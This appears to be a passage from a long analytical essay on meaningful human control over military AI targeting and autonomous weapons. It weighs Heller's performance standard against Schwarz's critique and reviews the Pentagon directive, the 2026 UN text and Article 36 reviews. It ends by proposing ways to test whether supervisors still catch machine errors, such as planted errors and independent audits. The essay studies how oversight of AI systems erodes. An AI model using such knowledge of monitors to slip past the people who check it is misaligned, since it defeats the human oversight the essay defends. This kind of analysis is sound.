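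His rule does not depend on it. The rule allows a state to use an autonomous weapon in a given kind of combat only if the state shows that the weapon would comply with the law there at least as well as soldiers would. Weapons could meet this standard soon at sea and in the air, but in close fighting in a city that may take decades or never happen. He and Lena Trabucco had already called for such situation-by-situation comparisons in *Beyond the Ban*.

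Heller says that his position, unlike his critics', is falsifiable. This is true of the rule, since a navy could compare a weapon's performance with that of human crews next month, but much less true of the prediction, because no failure today can refute a claim about what machines will do "one day".

### The argument against the paradigm

All this may justify using a particular machine. The technocratic paradigm is a broader belief, that war's problems, including the moral ones, are technical and will yield to better technology. If supervisors can lose the standard by which they judge a machine, there is an argument that the paradigm undermines itself:

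1. The paradigm promises people mastery over war through better technology.
2. Mastery requires a standard for judging the technology that does not come from the technology.
3. Each extension of the technology can replace the sources of that standard.
4. So the paradigm can destroy the mastery it promises.

Engineers do promise mastery. Koch says the working group on the Future Combat Air System asks how to design it "so that we control it and not the system us". But Heller makes no such promise. He wants fewer unlawful deaths and would gladly give up control during the battle to achieve that. The argument that control can be lost doesn't count against his position unless he also needs an independent standard.

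Engineers have more or less conceded that mastery requires an independent standard. Fraunhofer, the German research organisation where Koch works, accepts automated decisions where people are too slow, but its *Future Combat Air System* says that someone must be able to judge whether the underlying rules fit the particular use and are ethically justifiable there. This person need not be the pilot. An armed force can have mastery if somebody in it holds an independent standard and can get the machine changed or stopped. If nobody does, the machines may still work perfectly, but only by luck, and nobody will know whether they do.

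### Does the technology replace its own critics?

The claim that technology replaces the sources of the standard is empirical, and it may hold in some armed forces and not in others. It could happen through staff turnover, for example. Suppose an army has 100 people reviewing targets, all of whom learned the work before the software arrived. Each year a quarter of the reviewers leave, regardless of how they were trained, and the army trains their replacements on the software's past recommendations.

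| Years after the software arrives | Reviewers who learned without it | The same, if one newcomer in five learns without it |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 |
| 3 | 42 | 54 |
| 5 | 24 | 39 |
| 10 | 6 | 25 |

The armies in the middle and right-hand columns have the same software and differ only in their training budgets. The first almost runs out of people with an independent standard, although nobody decided to get rid of them. In the second, the number never falls below 20.

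Technology can also add independent sources, as when a camera exposes a radar's mistake, so it doesn't by itself determine whether an armed force ends up with more of them or fewer. Belief in the paradigm probably pushes the force towards fewer, because independent sources look dispensable to someone who judges everything by measured performance. People on the ground seem redundant when they agree with the software, and when they disagree they are usually wrong. In the earlier example of a very accurate machine and a weaker supervisor, the machine was right in 98 per cent of their disagreements. A budget officer who saw that figure would be tempted to cut the supervisor, even though nearly all of the supervisor's value as a check on the machine comes from the other 2 per cent.

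The evidence that this is happening is thin. The team of civilian-harm specialists at US Central Command shrank from ten people to one before the Minab strike, but nobody has shown that software was the reason. Twenty people with Maven can do the work of a targeting cell that once had more than two thousand. Some of those two thousand must have known things that the software didn't, but we can't tell from staff numbers how much of that knowledge the army kept.

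Outsiders could test the claim for a particular force by finding out how many of its staff can still find a target without the software, how often anyone checks a target against a source the software has not used, and who decides which is right when they conflict. Until someone does, we can conclude only that the paradigm can destroy the mastery it promises. Whether it does depends on decisions that the paradigm gives people little reason to make well.

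### Schwarz and the reasoning of the operator

Elke Schwarz, a political theorist at Queen Mary University of London, thinks the damage goes beyond a missing source of facts. In *Autonomous weapons systems, Artificial Intelligence and the problem of meaningful human control*, she rejects what she calls the instrumentalist view, that a weapon is a tool and its user decides what to do with it. She argues that people who work inside a system of sensors, screens and recommendations become part of it, and in time their reasoning comes to follow its logic. The software leaves out considerations that it can't express as data. The screen presents options and encourages quick action, and the operator comes to see a moral decision as a choice from a list.

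Two officers might see the same correct estimate that a strike will kill 12 civilians, under rules that allow up to 15. One checks whether 12 is within the limit, while the other asks whether the army should kill these 12 people. If the estimate were wrong, an independent source could correct it, but the first officer would still only compare the new figure with the limit. If Schwarz is right, an army could keep all its independent sources and still lose the second officer's moral judgment, which control requires.

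This also separates Schwarz from Filler, who worries that commanders will use AI as a pretext for surrendering judgement they still have. Schwarz fears that their judgement will have wasted away from lack of use, so that an army trying to reduce its moral risks ends up with people less able to recognise them.

She also raises more practical problems. An officer who knows a commander's prejudices can challenge an order that seems to reflect them, but can't easily know the biases of software. Operators can intervene only when they have a mental picture of how the system behaves, and frequent updates can make that picture outdated.

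### Where the idea comes from

Schwarz draws on the philosopher Günther Anders (1902–1992). Fuchs's *Günther Anders' Undiscovered Critical Theory of Technology* introduces Anders' work through the "Promethean gap", the idea that people can make more than they can imagine. A person can help to build a bomb that kills a hundred thousand people but can't picture that many deaths, so their imagination doesn't restrain them.

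Schwarz's *Silicon Valley Goes to War* makes more use of a second idea, "Promethean shame". Engineers can improve a machine every year, while people are still born with much the same abilities as their ancestors. Anders thought that people had begun to feel inferior to their products and to measure themselves by the standards of machines, and that they would then want to hand over their hardest decisions. In 1956, he called computers that take over such decisions "electronic conscience automatons", and pictured the human standing aside, relieved and triumphant, washing his hands of the burden.

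Anders also corresponded with Claude Eatherly, a former American pilot who had played a fairly minor part in the bombing of Hiroshima and felt immense guilt. *Crimes of Dispassion*, by Renic and Schwarz, recounts that Anders wrote to him about the "technification" of human life, in which people can contribute to terrible acts unknowingly and indirectly, like screws in a machine. However, Eatherly is an awkward example for the stronger thesis, because he had contributed in this way and his conscience still troubled him. He is better evidence for the Promethean gap, since his guilt came after the bombing.

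### Ethics as a display

Schwarz's clearest target is the "ethical governor", a program designed by the roboticist Ronald Arkin. As Schwarz describes it, the program compares a planned attack with the laws of war and the rules of engagement, then grants or denies the operator permission to fire. If it denies permission, the operator can click to see a reason, such as a ban on damaging cultural property. Two operators together can override it.

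Schwarz objects that the governor can't warn anyone when the system has mistaken a fighter who is disarming for a legitimate target, or when someone has set the acceptable number of civilian deaths too high. That is correct, and it is the problem of the green tick again, since the governor relies on the same identification as the weapon. The governor might still stop a vengeful crew from firing on a building everyone knows is a museum, but it is of little use to a crew trying to restrain the machine.

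Schwarz (2025), in *On the new demise of ethics*, extends the criticism to a style of moral thought. She argues that ethics is becoming technical, "an exercise in which systematic process matters more than substance". Trolley problems, collateral damage estimates and nuclear deterrence theory all reduce people to quantities to find the best outcome. Koch also dislikes the trolley problem, but on engineering grounds. He says that any system that forces someone to choose between killing five people and killing fifty is badly designed, and that there must be an emergency brake. This is often the most useful response to a trolley problem, but it doesn't help an officer whose enemy has put a rocket launcher next to a clinic, because the enemy designed that dilemma and will try to leave no way out.

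Schwarz's history is a problem for her thesis. If people already reasoned this way about trolleys and nuclear deterrence, computers on the battlefield can't be the main cause, and removing the computers might not bring back the older habits. Calculation can also prompt moral concern, since a commander who must look at an estimate of 12 deaths may think about people whom an earlier commander would have ignored.

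The direct evidence is also weak. Schwarz argues partly from phones, video games and commercial websites, and acknowledges that there is too little research on military interfaces. The experiments in which people absorbed an AI's errors give her some support, but they involved coloured cells rather than decisions to kill. The experiment with Israeli personnel points the other way. They distrusted the software most for strikes with a lot of collateral damage, which would be unlikely if using a machine had led them to see civilians as numbers. Schwarz has described a real risk, but nobody has yet shown how common it is or whether it lasts.

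### What Schwarz and Renic say to Heller

In *On the Pitfalls of Technophilic Reason* (2025), Schwarz and Neil Renic reply to Heller that critics need not believe soldiers are good or rational. They say that Heller examines human failings closely but compares them with an ideal machine. They prefer to judge these weapons by what the weapons do now, and cite a report that people using Maven could sign off on as many as 80 targets in an hour, or one every 45 seconds. On this account, the human stays in the system, but the job barely involves judgement.

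They also checked some of Heller's evidence for what machines can do. A figure of 94.78 per cent for recognising objects came from the company that made the software. A claim that another product, meant for places like shopping malls and hotels, could identify weapons with "nearly 95%" certainty came from a promotional video. Even if that figure is right, it may mean little in a war. If the detector also wrongly flagged 5 per cent of unarmed people, then in a crowd of 1,000 with ten armed men, it would flag nine or ten of the armed men and about 50 of the others.

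Heller accepts that states must not leave these judgements to companies with a commercial interest. But he asks why the problems with data and testing should count only against machines. Soldiers also meet situations they never trained for, and no exercise can give them a realistic fear of death. He adds that much of the law already has a "machine logic". It generally depends on things people can see, such as whether a man wears a uniform or has raised his hands, because soldiers are bad at judging what others are thinking. This is truer of the rules on surrender than of proportionality, and Heller allows that some cases, such as two boys playing with toy guns, need human judgement.

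Above all, Heller fairly objects that his critics never explain why a machine's failure to understand death should lead to more deaths. Schwarz and Renic had ended their article by saying that humanity is "an endless disappointment in war" but that people will miss it when it is gone, which won't satisfy someone who thinks the machine would have spared a particular family. They are more persuasive about how the human's job changes. Answering a similar worry from another critic, Marta Bo, Heller says that if targeting software helps soldiers identify targets more accurately, it "enables" them rather than hampering them. But an officer can get better results from software while becoming less able to tell when it is wrong, so an army would have to measure both accuracy and control.

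### Could better explanations restore control?

A defender of the paradigm might accept that current supervisors struggle to keep control and say that designers should give them better tools. Fraunhofer FKIE's *How to implement ethical and legal principles for AI in defence* describes a project in which pilots can use an AI that explains itself in a simulated targeting cycle. Fraunhofer's *Future Air Combat Technologies (FACT)* aims at "ethical and legal compliance by design". The abstract of *Controlling Command*, an essay from the US National Defense University, links permission to use AI in combat to clear, explainable reasoning.

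Explanations can help. An explanation that highlighted the snow would immediately reveal the flaw in the program that distinguished wolves from huskies by their background, but only because the people looking at it already know that snow isn't part of a wolf. If they had learned what wolves look like from the program, the highlighted snow would reassure them that it was working.

Koch hopes that explanation will turn AI from a black box into at least a "gray box". He compares the user to a hunter who doesn't know what goes on in the dog's soul but has trained it and knows how to use it. Rieks similarly says that drivers can use satellite navigation without knowing how it works. Both comparisons leave out how users check the result. The hunter can see whether the dog has brought back a duck, and the driver recognises the street, but an officer who has followed a recommendation to bomb a building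 may have no comparable way to check.

Designers could do the most good by helping supervisors use knowledge that does not come from the machine, though somebody still has to supply that knowledge. A screen could show the age of the record behind each target, or hide the recommendation until the officer has written down an independent view. Koch's demonstrator also shows operators that an enemy can disrupt the AI, which is more useful than making the AI look trustworthy.

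### Could reliable results replace control?

Heller goes further, arguing that if people are bad at controlling weapons in battle, an army should demand reliable results instead of human control. Heller writes that "we want humans in the loop if we cannot trust autonomous weapons", and would take them out of it if the weapons can be trusted.

Someone has to decide what counts as a reliable result. Suppose software marks 1,000 men as members of an armed group. Of these, 850 are fighters, 100 are civil defence workers employed by the same organisation, and 50 have no connection to the group. If the test counts every employee as a member, the software is right 95 per cent of the time. If it counts only fighters, the figure is 85 per cent. If soldiers get 90 per cent right under either definition, the software passes Heller's test under the first definition but fails it under the second. Further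 testing cannot settle which definition to use, because that is a legal and moral question about whom the army may attack.

The certifiers must also choose what to count. Suppose soldiers find 100 targets in a month and get 10 per cent of them wrong, while software finds 1,000 and gets 5 per cent wrong. The software's error rate is half as high, but the army attacks 50 wrong targets instead of 10. Heller wants as few civilian casualties as possible, so he should care about the total as well as the rate. Using the software might still be right if the extra strikes shortened the war, but someone would have to judge whether they did, because a test of the weapon can't show that. Heller thinks the most persuasive objection to autonomous weapons is that they could make it easier for democracies to go to war, because fewer of their soldiers would die. He adds that fewer civilian deaths could have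 the same effect.

Heller expects certifiers to decide well because they work in "the cooler moments before combat begins". Calm helps prevent errors caused by panic and anger, but it does little to correct a mistake that everyone shares. Several reviews over several years, most of them presumably in peacetime, failed to correct the record that listed the Minab school as a military site. Certifiers need an independent standard as much as supervisors do, though they have a better chance of getting one because they can take months over it. Relying on certifiers therefore makes the problem easier to solve but doesn't remove it.

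His answer is weakest when the aims of a war change. Suppose an army sets out to destroy a militia, and six months later the government wants a ceasefire that only the militia's commander can deliver. The commander is still a lawful target. A system certified to find and kill such people will keep doing so lawfully and accurately, with disastrous results, and its error rate will not change. An officer could update the system in a minute, but first has to notice that killing the commander no longer serves the war's aims.

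Heller discusses a small case of this kind from Anzio in the Second World War, where some British soldiers saw a German soldier enjoying the spring day and scared him away instead of shooting him. Their sergeant said they should have killed him, because he would now tell his friends where the trenches were. Heller takes the sergeant's argument seriously, since the law allows soldiers to kill an enemy who will probably try to kill them later. The sergeant may well have been right, but his reason concerned the trenches and the days ahead, which a test of legal compliance leaves out.

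Heller's proposal still holds in some cases. In a ship's defence against missiles, people can define a good result, measure it and expect the definition to last, so it makes sense to prefer a machine that works to a sailor who feels in charge. The proposal is weaker for a campaign against people in a city, where the definition of success is disputed and may change halfway through.

### Could governments keep control?

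Heller could reply that ministers decide the aims of a war and don't need to watch each strike. This leads to a third defence, that people should look for control at the level of policy. A text from the Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law at the University of Pennsylvania treats human control broadly, as the structures people create to manage the conduct of war. Research summarised by the Montreal AI Ethics Institute treats it as something many people exercise over long periods, before and during operations. *The Realities of Autonomous Weapons* (2025) includes a chapter on expanding the idea of human control from military operations to democratic governance.

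A parliament can stop a war, which no supervisor at a screen can do. It also has more sources of information than a targeting officer, including diplomats, journalists, courts and voters. Koch gives the example of a German law that would have given pilots rules for shooting down a hijacked airliner. The Bundestag passed it, but the Federal Constitutional Court overturned it. Koch reads this as a ban on turning such decisions into algorithms. That stretches the judgment, which had more to do with the dignity of the passengers, but the case does show an institution rejecting a military procedure by a standard that did not come from the military.

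However, a minister can ban a weapon or close a programme but can't spot the wrong building on a target list. Governments also tend to act late. Even ministers with full authority can still be misled, like the drone's supervisor with a faulty screen, if they judge a campaign by the number of targets struck and the share that reviewers approved. Both figures come from the process the ministers are supposed to control.

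The race for speed creates a further difficulty, which defenders of military AI have raised themselves. If a country must adopt whatever its opponents adopt or lose every conflict, as Rieks suggests, its parliament has little left to decide. Pope Francis's complaint about judging power by supposed necessity applies here. *How to Prevent the Guernica of AI*, a paper from the think tank cep, identifies this pressure in the dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic over the safety guardrails on Claude. It argues that the people deploying these systems treat accountability as an operational liability rather than a requirement. But the necessity is usually overstated. Few countries bought weapons like Harpy when the technology was fairly easy to get, and those that went without did not all lose their wars.

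Human control over policy is therefore real, and it is the hardest kind for a machine to take over by supplying the standard people judge by. But it lasts only while governments keep paying for information that their targeting systems did not produce, and keep taking it seriously when it is unwelcome.

### What is refuted

The argument is compatible with using technology. It does not show that a military should prefer a less accurate bomb or have sailors do by hand what Phalanx does better. In some cases machines give people more control, as when a second sensor reveals the first one's mistake. Rieks and Koch are also right that refusing a tool that would spare civilians is a moral choice that has victims too.

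Engineers cannot solve the problem of control just by building a good enough machine, so control is not purely a design problem. They can add an explanation, a confidence score or an ethical governor, but each adds another output that somebody has to judge. At some point that judgement has to rest on knowledge from outside the machine. Engineers can make this knowledge easier to use, but if they build it into the machine, it is no longer independent of the machine.

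A defender of the technocratic paradigm could widen the word "design" to cover training, staffing, budgets, inspections and freedom of the press. Control may well be a design problem in that sense, but this view would no longer be the technocratic paradigm, because the designers would include generals, judges and voters, and better technology would be only part of their work.

The paradigm's moral claim fails for a different reason, which doesn't depend on anyone losing control. In the ceasefire example, the machine works, the officers understand it, and the strike hits its intended target, but the strike is still wrong. A more accurate weapon would only have made it more likely to succeed.

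## Would present rules prevent or reveal a loss of control?

If engineers can't secure control just by building better machines, governments can try to do it with rules. To control a machine, supervisors need the authority to intervene, information about what it is doing, time to act, enough competence to understand it, and an independent standard for judging it. The most important rules and proposals are a US directive, a UN text on autonomous weapons, and a treaty duty to review new weapons. They were written mainly for weapons and barely cover the software that draws up target lists.

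### The American directive

The Pentagon issued Directive 3000.09, on autonomy in weapons, in 2012 and reissued it in January 2023. It mainly requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. More concretely, the 2023 text also requires developers to test a weapon in realistic conditions against an enemy who adapts. The weapon must complete its attack within the time and area the commander intended, or else stop or prompt for further input. Operators must have training and an easily understood interface with clear procedures for switching functions on and off.

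Senior officials must approve most autonomous weapons before development and again before use. Supervised defences like Phalanx don't need this approval when they protect a crewed ship or base, and the deputy secretary of defense can waive it in urgent cases.

This is a fairly demanding form of advance control. But the directive sets no minimum time for a decision and doesn't define "appropriate". The tests can show that a weapon works without showing whether its operator would notice if it stopped working.

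The directive also applies only to weapon systems. It covers software that suggests targets to an operator as part of a weapon, but not autonomous systems that aren't weapons. If a program in an office produces a list of buildings and a pilot bombs them with ordinary guided bombs, the program probably needs no approval under the directive, even though it did most of the work of finding the targets.

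### DiNapoli's case against the loop

*The End of the Loop* (DiNapoli, 2026) also identifies a gap in the rules for AI that helps to develop targets. Jason DiNapoli, a US Army lawyer, finds four faults in the Pentagon's practice of judging AI by whether a human is in or on the loop. He argues that the Pentagon should instead make meaningful human control its standard for targeting.

First, people can define the loop however they like. Adaptive cruise control keeps a car at a safe distance from the one ahead. The driver is in the loop if the loop is driving the car, but on it if the loop is only keeping the distance. The same goes for the drones that the US Air Force is developing to fly alongside its fighters. A pilot might tell a drone to attack a radar site, and the drone might then break off to deal with a threat to the pilot. Whether the pilot was in the loop depends on which decision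 one counts.

Second, the term "human in the loop" sets no standard for what that person has to do. DiNapoli cites the legal scholars Rebecca Crootof, Margot Kaminski and Nicholson Price, who list nine roles that people play in automated decisions. These include correcting errors, slowing the process down, and being a "warm body" whose job somebody wants to preserve. A person in any of these roles counts as a human in the loop.

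His third objection to the loop is that it directs attention to the operator and away from the people who designed and tested the system. In August 2017 the destroyer USS *John S. McCain* collided with a tanker near Singapore, and ten sailors died. The Navy blamed the crew for complacency and poor knowledge of their equipment, and charged the captain and a chief petty officer. Accident investigators later found that the new touch-screen steering system had made the crew's errors more likely. It let another station take over the steering unilaterally, and the crew became confused after control moved by accident. Nobody responsible for developing or installing the system is known to have faced consequences.

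The last fault is that the loop puts the machine at the centre and defines the human's position in relation to it, although war is a human activity in which machines should remain tools. This is more a complaint about emphasis than an independent argument.

DiNapoli is right about the first three faults, but dropping the term "loop" would change less than it seems to. He acknowledges that the term appears nowhere in Pentagon policy, so he is mostly criticising how officials talk. "Meaningful" also has no threshold until somebody defines one. He also wants to assess whole systems of people and machines, but these have unclear boundaries too. In the Minab case, the system could be just the officer who approved the school as a target, or it could also include the analyst who noticed in 2019 that the building had changed and recorded the change in the wrong tool. The wider boundary is more useful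 to an investigator because it includes the mistake, but it makes it harder to say in advance who has to check what.

He thinks the Pentagon already applies something like meaningful human control in practice, though in a disjointed way. That is awkward for the American diplomats who rejected the term "human control" at the UN in March 2026.

### What the UN text lost

The UN expert group finished its work in early September 2026. Since 2023, its task had been to draft elements of an instrument "without prejudging its nature" (Automated Decision Research, *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE*, 2026), which left open whether the instrument would be legally binding. According to Arab News' *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026), 128 countries agreed to the final version.

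They agreed partly because the group had removed a good deal from it. 한겨레21's *‘인간 통제’ 문턱 낮아진 AI 무기, 재앙 되나* (2026), an article in a South Korean weekly, compares the final report with the chair's draft of 5 June. Several provisions that could have helped to prevent or reveal a loss of control had disappeared:

- States would have had to be able to predict, rely on, trace and explain how their weapons work.
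- Nobody could have used a weapon whose effects they couldn't anticipate and limit as the law requires.
- A weapon already in operation could not have substantially changed its targets or mission limits without a person's action or approval.
- States would have reviewed changes to existing weapons that affected how they find, select or attack targets.
- One item would have limited how many attacks a weapon could carry out by itself.

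Russia, India and Israel said terms like "traceability" were unclear. A delegate from the University of Nottingham replied that engineers already used these terms, and defined traceability as recording, keeping and reconstructing a weapon's inputs, outputs and behaviour. Turkey argued that absolute predictability was unrealistic for systems that learn, and Pakistan answered that nobody was asking for it.

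On the ban on unpredictable effects, Israel said the law requires a reasonable effort to estimate harm from the available information, but doesn't require anyone to foresee a weapon's effects as such. The United States said the ban repeated another provision that lets states use these weapons only in line with international law. The American argument is fair for this ban, because the laws of war already prohibit indiscriminate attacks, but it doesn't work for traceability, because those laws contain no comparable duty to keep records of what a machine did. Without such records, investigators may be unable to tell whether a supervisor had a real chance to stop an attack.

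Delegates also argued over whether to require "human judgement and control" or "control and human judgement". Pakistan had earlier explained judgement as deciding whether a target is lawful and whether the harm to civilians would be excessive, and control as the ability to act on that decision by starting, stopping or changing an attack. Supporters of the first phrase feared that the second would allow control by a machine. According to the weekly, the United States and others got "human control" removed.

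A less noticed cut may matter even more for the supervisor's standard. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) notes in its *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) that earlier drafts limited autonomous weapons to "military objectives by nature", such as tanks, warships and military radars. That limit was gone by July. The ICRC wanted it back because other targets can change status. For example, a civilian bus that carries troops in the morning may be carrying passengers again by the afternoon.

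The limit would also have made supervision easier, because people can recognise a tank without the software's help but can't easily tell whether a bus is still a lawful target.

The November review conference had to decide what to do with the text. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) had called it a sufficient basis for negotiating a treaty, though it didn't reflect all the progress the experts had made. Seven countries, including Austria, Brazil and Mexico, proposed starting those negotiations, and campaigners counted 98 states that supported a binding instrument or were open to one. But the convention works by consensus, and the United States and Russia blocked the proposal, according to Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026). The United States preferred voluntary norms, and Russia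 maintained that existing law was enough.

The conference instead gave the experts two more years, 2027 and 2028, to "elaborate" an instrument, and put off deciding whether it will be binding. The UN's disarmament chief called this a significant achievement but conceded that the glass was "half full or half empty", according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). Supervisors will therefore probably get no binding rule from this process before 2028, and the experts will start from a text with fewer safeguards than the one they had in June.

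### The duty to review new weapons

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions, is binding on most countries. It requires a state that develops or acquires a new weapon, means or method of warfare to determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances.

"Means or method of warfare" is broader than "weapon", so a state could well read the duty as covering targeting software. The new UN text may also be broad enough to include such software. It describes an autonomous weapon as "a combination of one or more weapons and technological components operating together" that can identify, select and engage a target without intervention by a human operator. Earlier drafts said the components had to be "functionally integrated". EJIL: Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026), a post by Aurel Sari, illustrates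 the difference with a weather station that sends data to a missile battery. The battery can fire without the data, so the station is not functionally integrated, but the two could be said to operate together.

The new wording, read literally, could also cover a sensor or an analysis program that is merely capable of feeding data to an autonomous weapon, and states might then have to review it. Sari doubts that the delegates clearly intended this, and the chair said that the new phrase meant the same as the old one. The new wording wouldn't cover a program whose recommendations always go to an officer, because the officer's approval counts as human intervention. The program falls outside the definition even if the officer approves every recommendation by reflex and so provides no check.

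Even when states carry out reviews, the reviews have several weaknesses as a safeguard for control. The state reviews its own weapon and doesn't have to publish the result. Neither the United States nor Israel has joined the protocol, although the United States reviews its weapons under its own policy. Reviewers ask whether an army could lawfully use the weapon, which is a different question from whether the supervisor could tell when it goes wrong. They also examine one version of the weapon, although the army may retrain its software every month. Sooner or later an update changes the software enough to require a new review, but Article 36 doesn't specify how much change is enough.

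A thorough reviewer could still do a lot within these limits. To decide whether software will be lawful in use, the reviewer has to know how often it is wrong and how many of its mistakes people catch, so a ministry could refuse to approve any system whose developer can't supply both figures.

| What the supervisor needs | Directive 3000.09 (2023) | UN text (September 2026, not binding) | Article 36 review |
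|---|---|---|---|
| Authority to intervene | Yes | Partly, in disputed wording | Not directly |
| Information | Yes, through the interface | Weakly, without duties to trace or explain | Only for the reviewer |
| Time | No minimum | No minimum | No minimum |
| Competence | Yes, through training | In general terms at most | Not directly |
| Independent standard | In tests, but not for the operator | No | For the law, but not for the facts |
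| **Covers decision-support software?** | Only as part of a weapon | Possibly, if it can feed an autonomous weapon | Possibly, as a means of warfare |

### How practice changes what counts as enough

Even a well-written rule can weaken without anyone amending it, as Bode and Watts argued about air defence. *Emerging Norms around Military Applications of AI* (Bode, 2025) extends the argument to other systems. It distinguishes legal norms, which states write down, from social norms, which are shared and mostly unspoken ideas of what is appropriate. States widely accept the legal principle that people must keep enough control over force, but social norms determine how much control is enough.

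One of Bode's newer examples is loitering munitions, which at least 15 armed forces have. In 2021 a UN panel reported that forces affiliated with the Libyan government had used one model, the Turkish Kargu-2, to attack militias without human supervision. The manufacturer, STM, replied that an operator carries out every mission, in line with the "Man-in-the-Loop principle". But it had earlier advertised the drone's "autonomous and manual modes". Outsiders can't tell from this what happened in Libya, but a buyer could reasonably conclude that the requirement for human approval can be turned off.

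Suppose an army reviews each target for 30 minutes, and each new system cuts the review time by a tenth. After ten systems, the review takes about ten and a half minutes, and after twenty, less than four. A 20-minute minimum would block the fourth cut, but a rule that requires an "appropriate" time might never stop the decline, because people judge what is appropriate partly by what they did last year.

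Armed forces would need different fixed minimums for different tasks, because 20 minutes is far too long for missile defence and may be too short for a crowded building. Bode's argument also doesn't show that standards only fall. Practice can tighten after a scandal, as Central Command's procedures did after Minab. But a scandal happens only if somebody notices the mistake, and small cuts in review time go through every year without causing one.

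### What the supplier decides

Armed forces increasingly buy AI from companies, which have their own views about its use. In early 2026 the Pentagon wanted its AI suppliers to allow any lawful use of their models. Anthropic, whose model Claude was already in use on classified networks, refused to drop its restrictions on mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. It argued that current models were not reliable enough to run weapons without a person. The Pentagon said it had no plans for either use, that the law already set the limits, and that a private company shouldn't have a veto over military operations.

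On 27 February President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products and gave the Pentagon six months to phase them out. The Pentagon also moved to label the company a supply chain risk, and Anthropic went to court. The war with Iran began the next day, while Claude was still running inside Maven.

Both sides had a point. Voters can remove a government that misuses force but not a company's managers, and it would be strange if a firm's terms of service decided how a country fights. But a manufacturer often knows best where its product fails, and most people would want an engineer to refuse to certify an aircraft for flights it can't survive. Still, neither position does much to help an officer reviewing a list of targets. Anthropic's restriction concerned weapons that attack with no human involved, so it didn't prevent Claude from helping find targets for a person to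 approve. The Pentagon's position rests on lawful use, but an officer who approves a wrong target in good faith may not have broken any law.

Suppliers also influence targeting through their models' defaults, which no contract mentions, such as how cautiously a model describes an unclear photograph or how readily it calls a group of men a military unit. Officers who work with one model for years may come to regard its defaults as normal. One proposal is that armed forces should be able to replace any supplier's model with another, so that no company's defaults become the standard.

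Comparing two models' answers would help only to a limited extent. Suppose an army runs two models on 500 old cases where it knows the right answers, and they disagree about 60. The first model is wrong in 25 of these and the second in 35. Both give the same wrong answer in another 20 cases. Officers who checked only the disagreements would find 25 of the first model's 45 mistakes and miss the 20 it shares with the second. The experiments on language models showed that models from different companies share many of their errors, so the number of shared mistakes could be much larger.

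Replacing a model also takes money and time, because the army has to test the new one and train people to use it. The six-month phase-out suggests that this is hard even when the president orders it. By the time an army changes models, the old model's judgements may already be in the army's databases, training material and officers' habits. Being able to switch suppliers therefore protects an army from depending on one company, but only partly reduces its dependence on machines.

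### How an army could find out

An army has at least four ways to measure whether its supervisors still control their software.

The army could plant known errors among the real recommendations and count how many its analysts catch. Airports already do this by projecting images of guns and bombs onto X-rays of real luggage. Two planted cases a day would take up one of the 30 hours that the five analysts spend reviewing 60 recommendations, at 30 minutes each. After 50 days they would have seen 100 planted cases, and if they caught 80, the army could be fairly confident that they catch between 72 and 88 per cent of errors like these.

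The main danger is that someone could attack a planted target by mistake, so the army would need a very reliable way to remove planted cases, or would have to use old cases in separate sessions. The method also misses errors that nobody knows about, though testers can still plant known kinds of error. For example, planting an old record of a barracks that has since become a clinic would show whether reviewers look at recent photographs. No armed force is publicly known to test its target reviewers this way.

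Records of when officers override the software are easier to collect, but the number of rejections reveals little without the reasons. If officers reject 100 targets and cite the software's low confidence score for 90 of them, they are mostly repeating the software's own assessment. If they cite a phone call or a recent photograph that the software hadn't used, they still have other sources of information. Officers may reject fewer targets to avoid writing reasons, though an army could reduce this problem by also requiring reasons for a random sample of approvals. The records would still miss mistakes that officers and the software both make, because nobody overrides those. Military systems often log what operators do, but armed forces don't generally publish how often their officers overrule targeting software, or why.

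Exercises without the machine show whether people can still do the work. If a targeting cell worked by hand one day in twenty, it would lose up to 5 per cent of its output. Armed forces already prepare this way for the loss of other technologies. The US Naval Academy, for example, resumed teaching navigation by the stars in 2015, partly in case satellite navigation fails. But analysts who learned from the software may repeat its errors when working without it, as the volunteers in the tissue-sample experiment did after the AI was gone. Examiners therefore have to compare the analysts' choices with answers that didn't come from the software.

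The most direct measure is to check a random sample of approved targets against independent evidence, but this also takes the most work. If investigators check 300 targets and find no mistakes, the army can be about 95 per cent confident that fewer than 1 per cent of its approved targets are wrong. At three working days per target, this would keep four people busy for about a year. Some sites will be in enemy territory or in ruins, and investigators can't just leave these out, because if they can settle only 200 of the 300 cases, the other 100 might contain most of the mistakes.

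Israeli officers described to *+972 Magazine* a hand check of Lavender's names, which is a version of this measure, but a single check can't show whether the software or its reviewers get worse afterwards. The American military investigates reports of civilian deaths, but those cases are not a random sample, because they depend on someone surviving or caring enough to complain.

Of the four, only independent checks can reveal an error that the machine, its supervisors and the army's testers all share. They are also the easiest to cut, because a force that stops checking will find fewer mistakes. A defence ministry could order regular checks without waiting for a treaty, and could protect them by giving the work and its budget to people who don't report to the campaign's commander.
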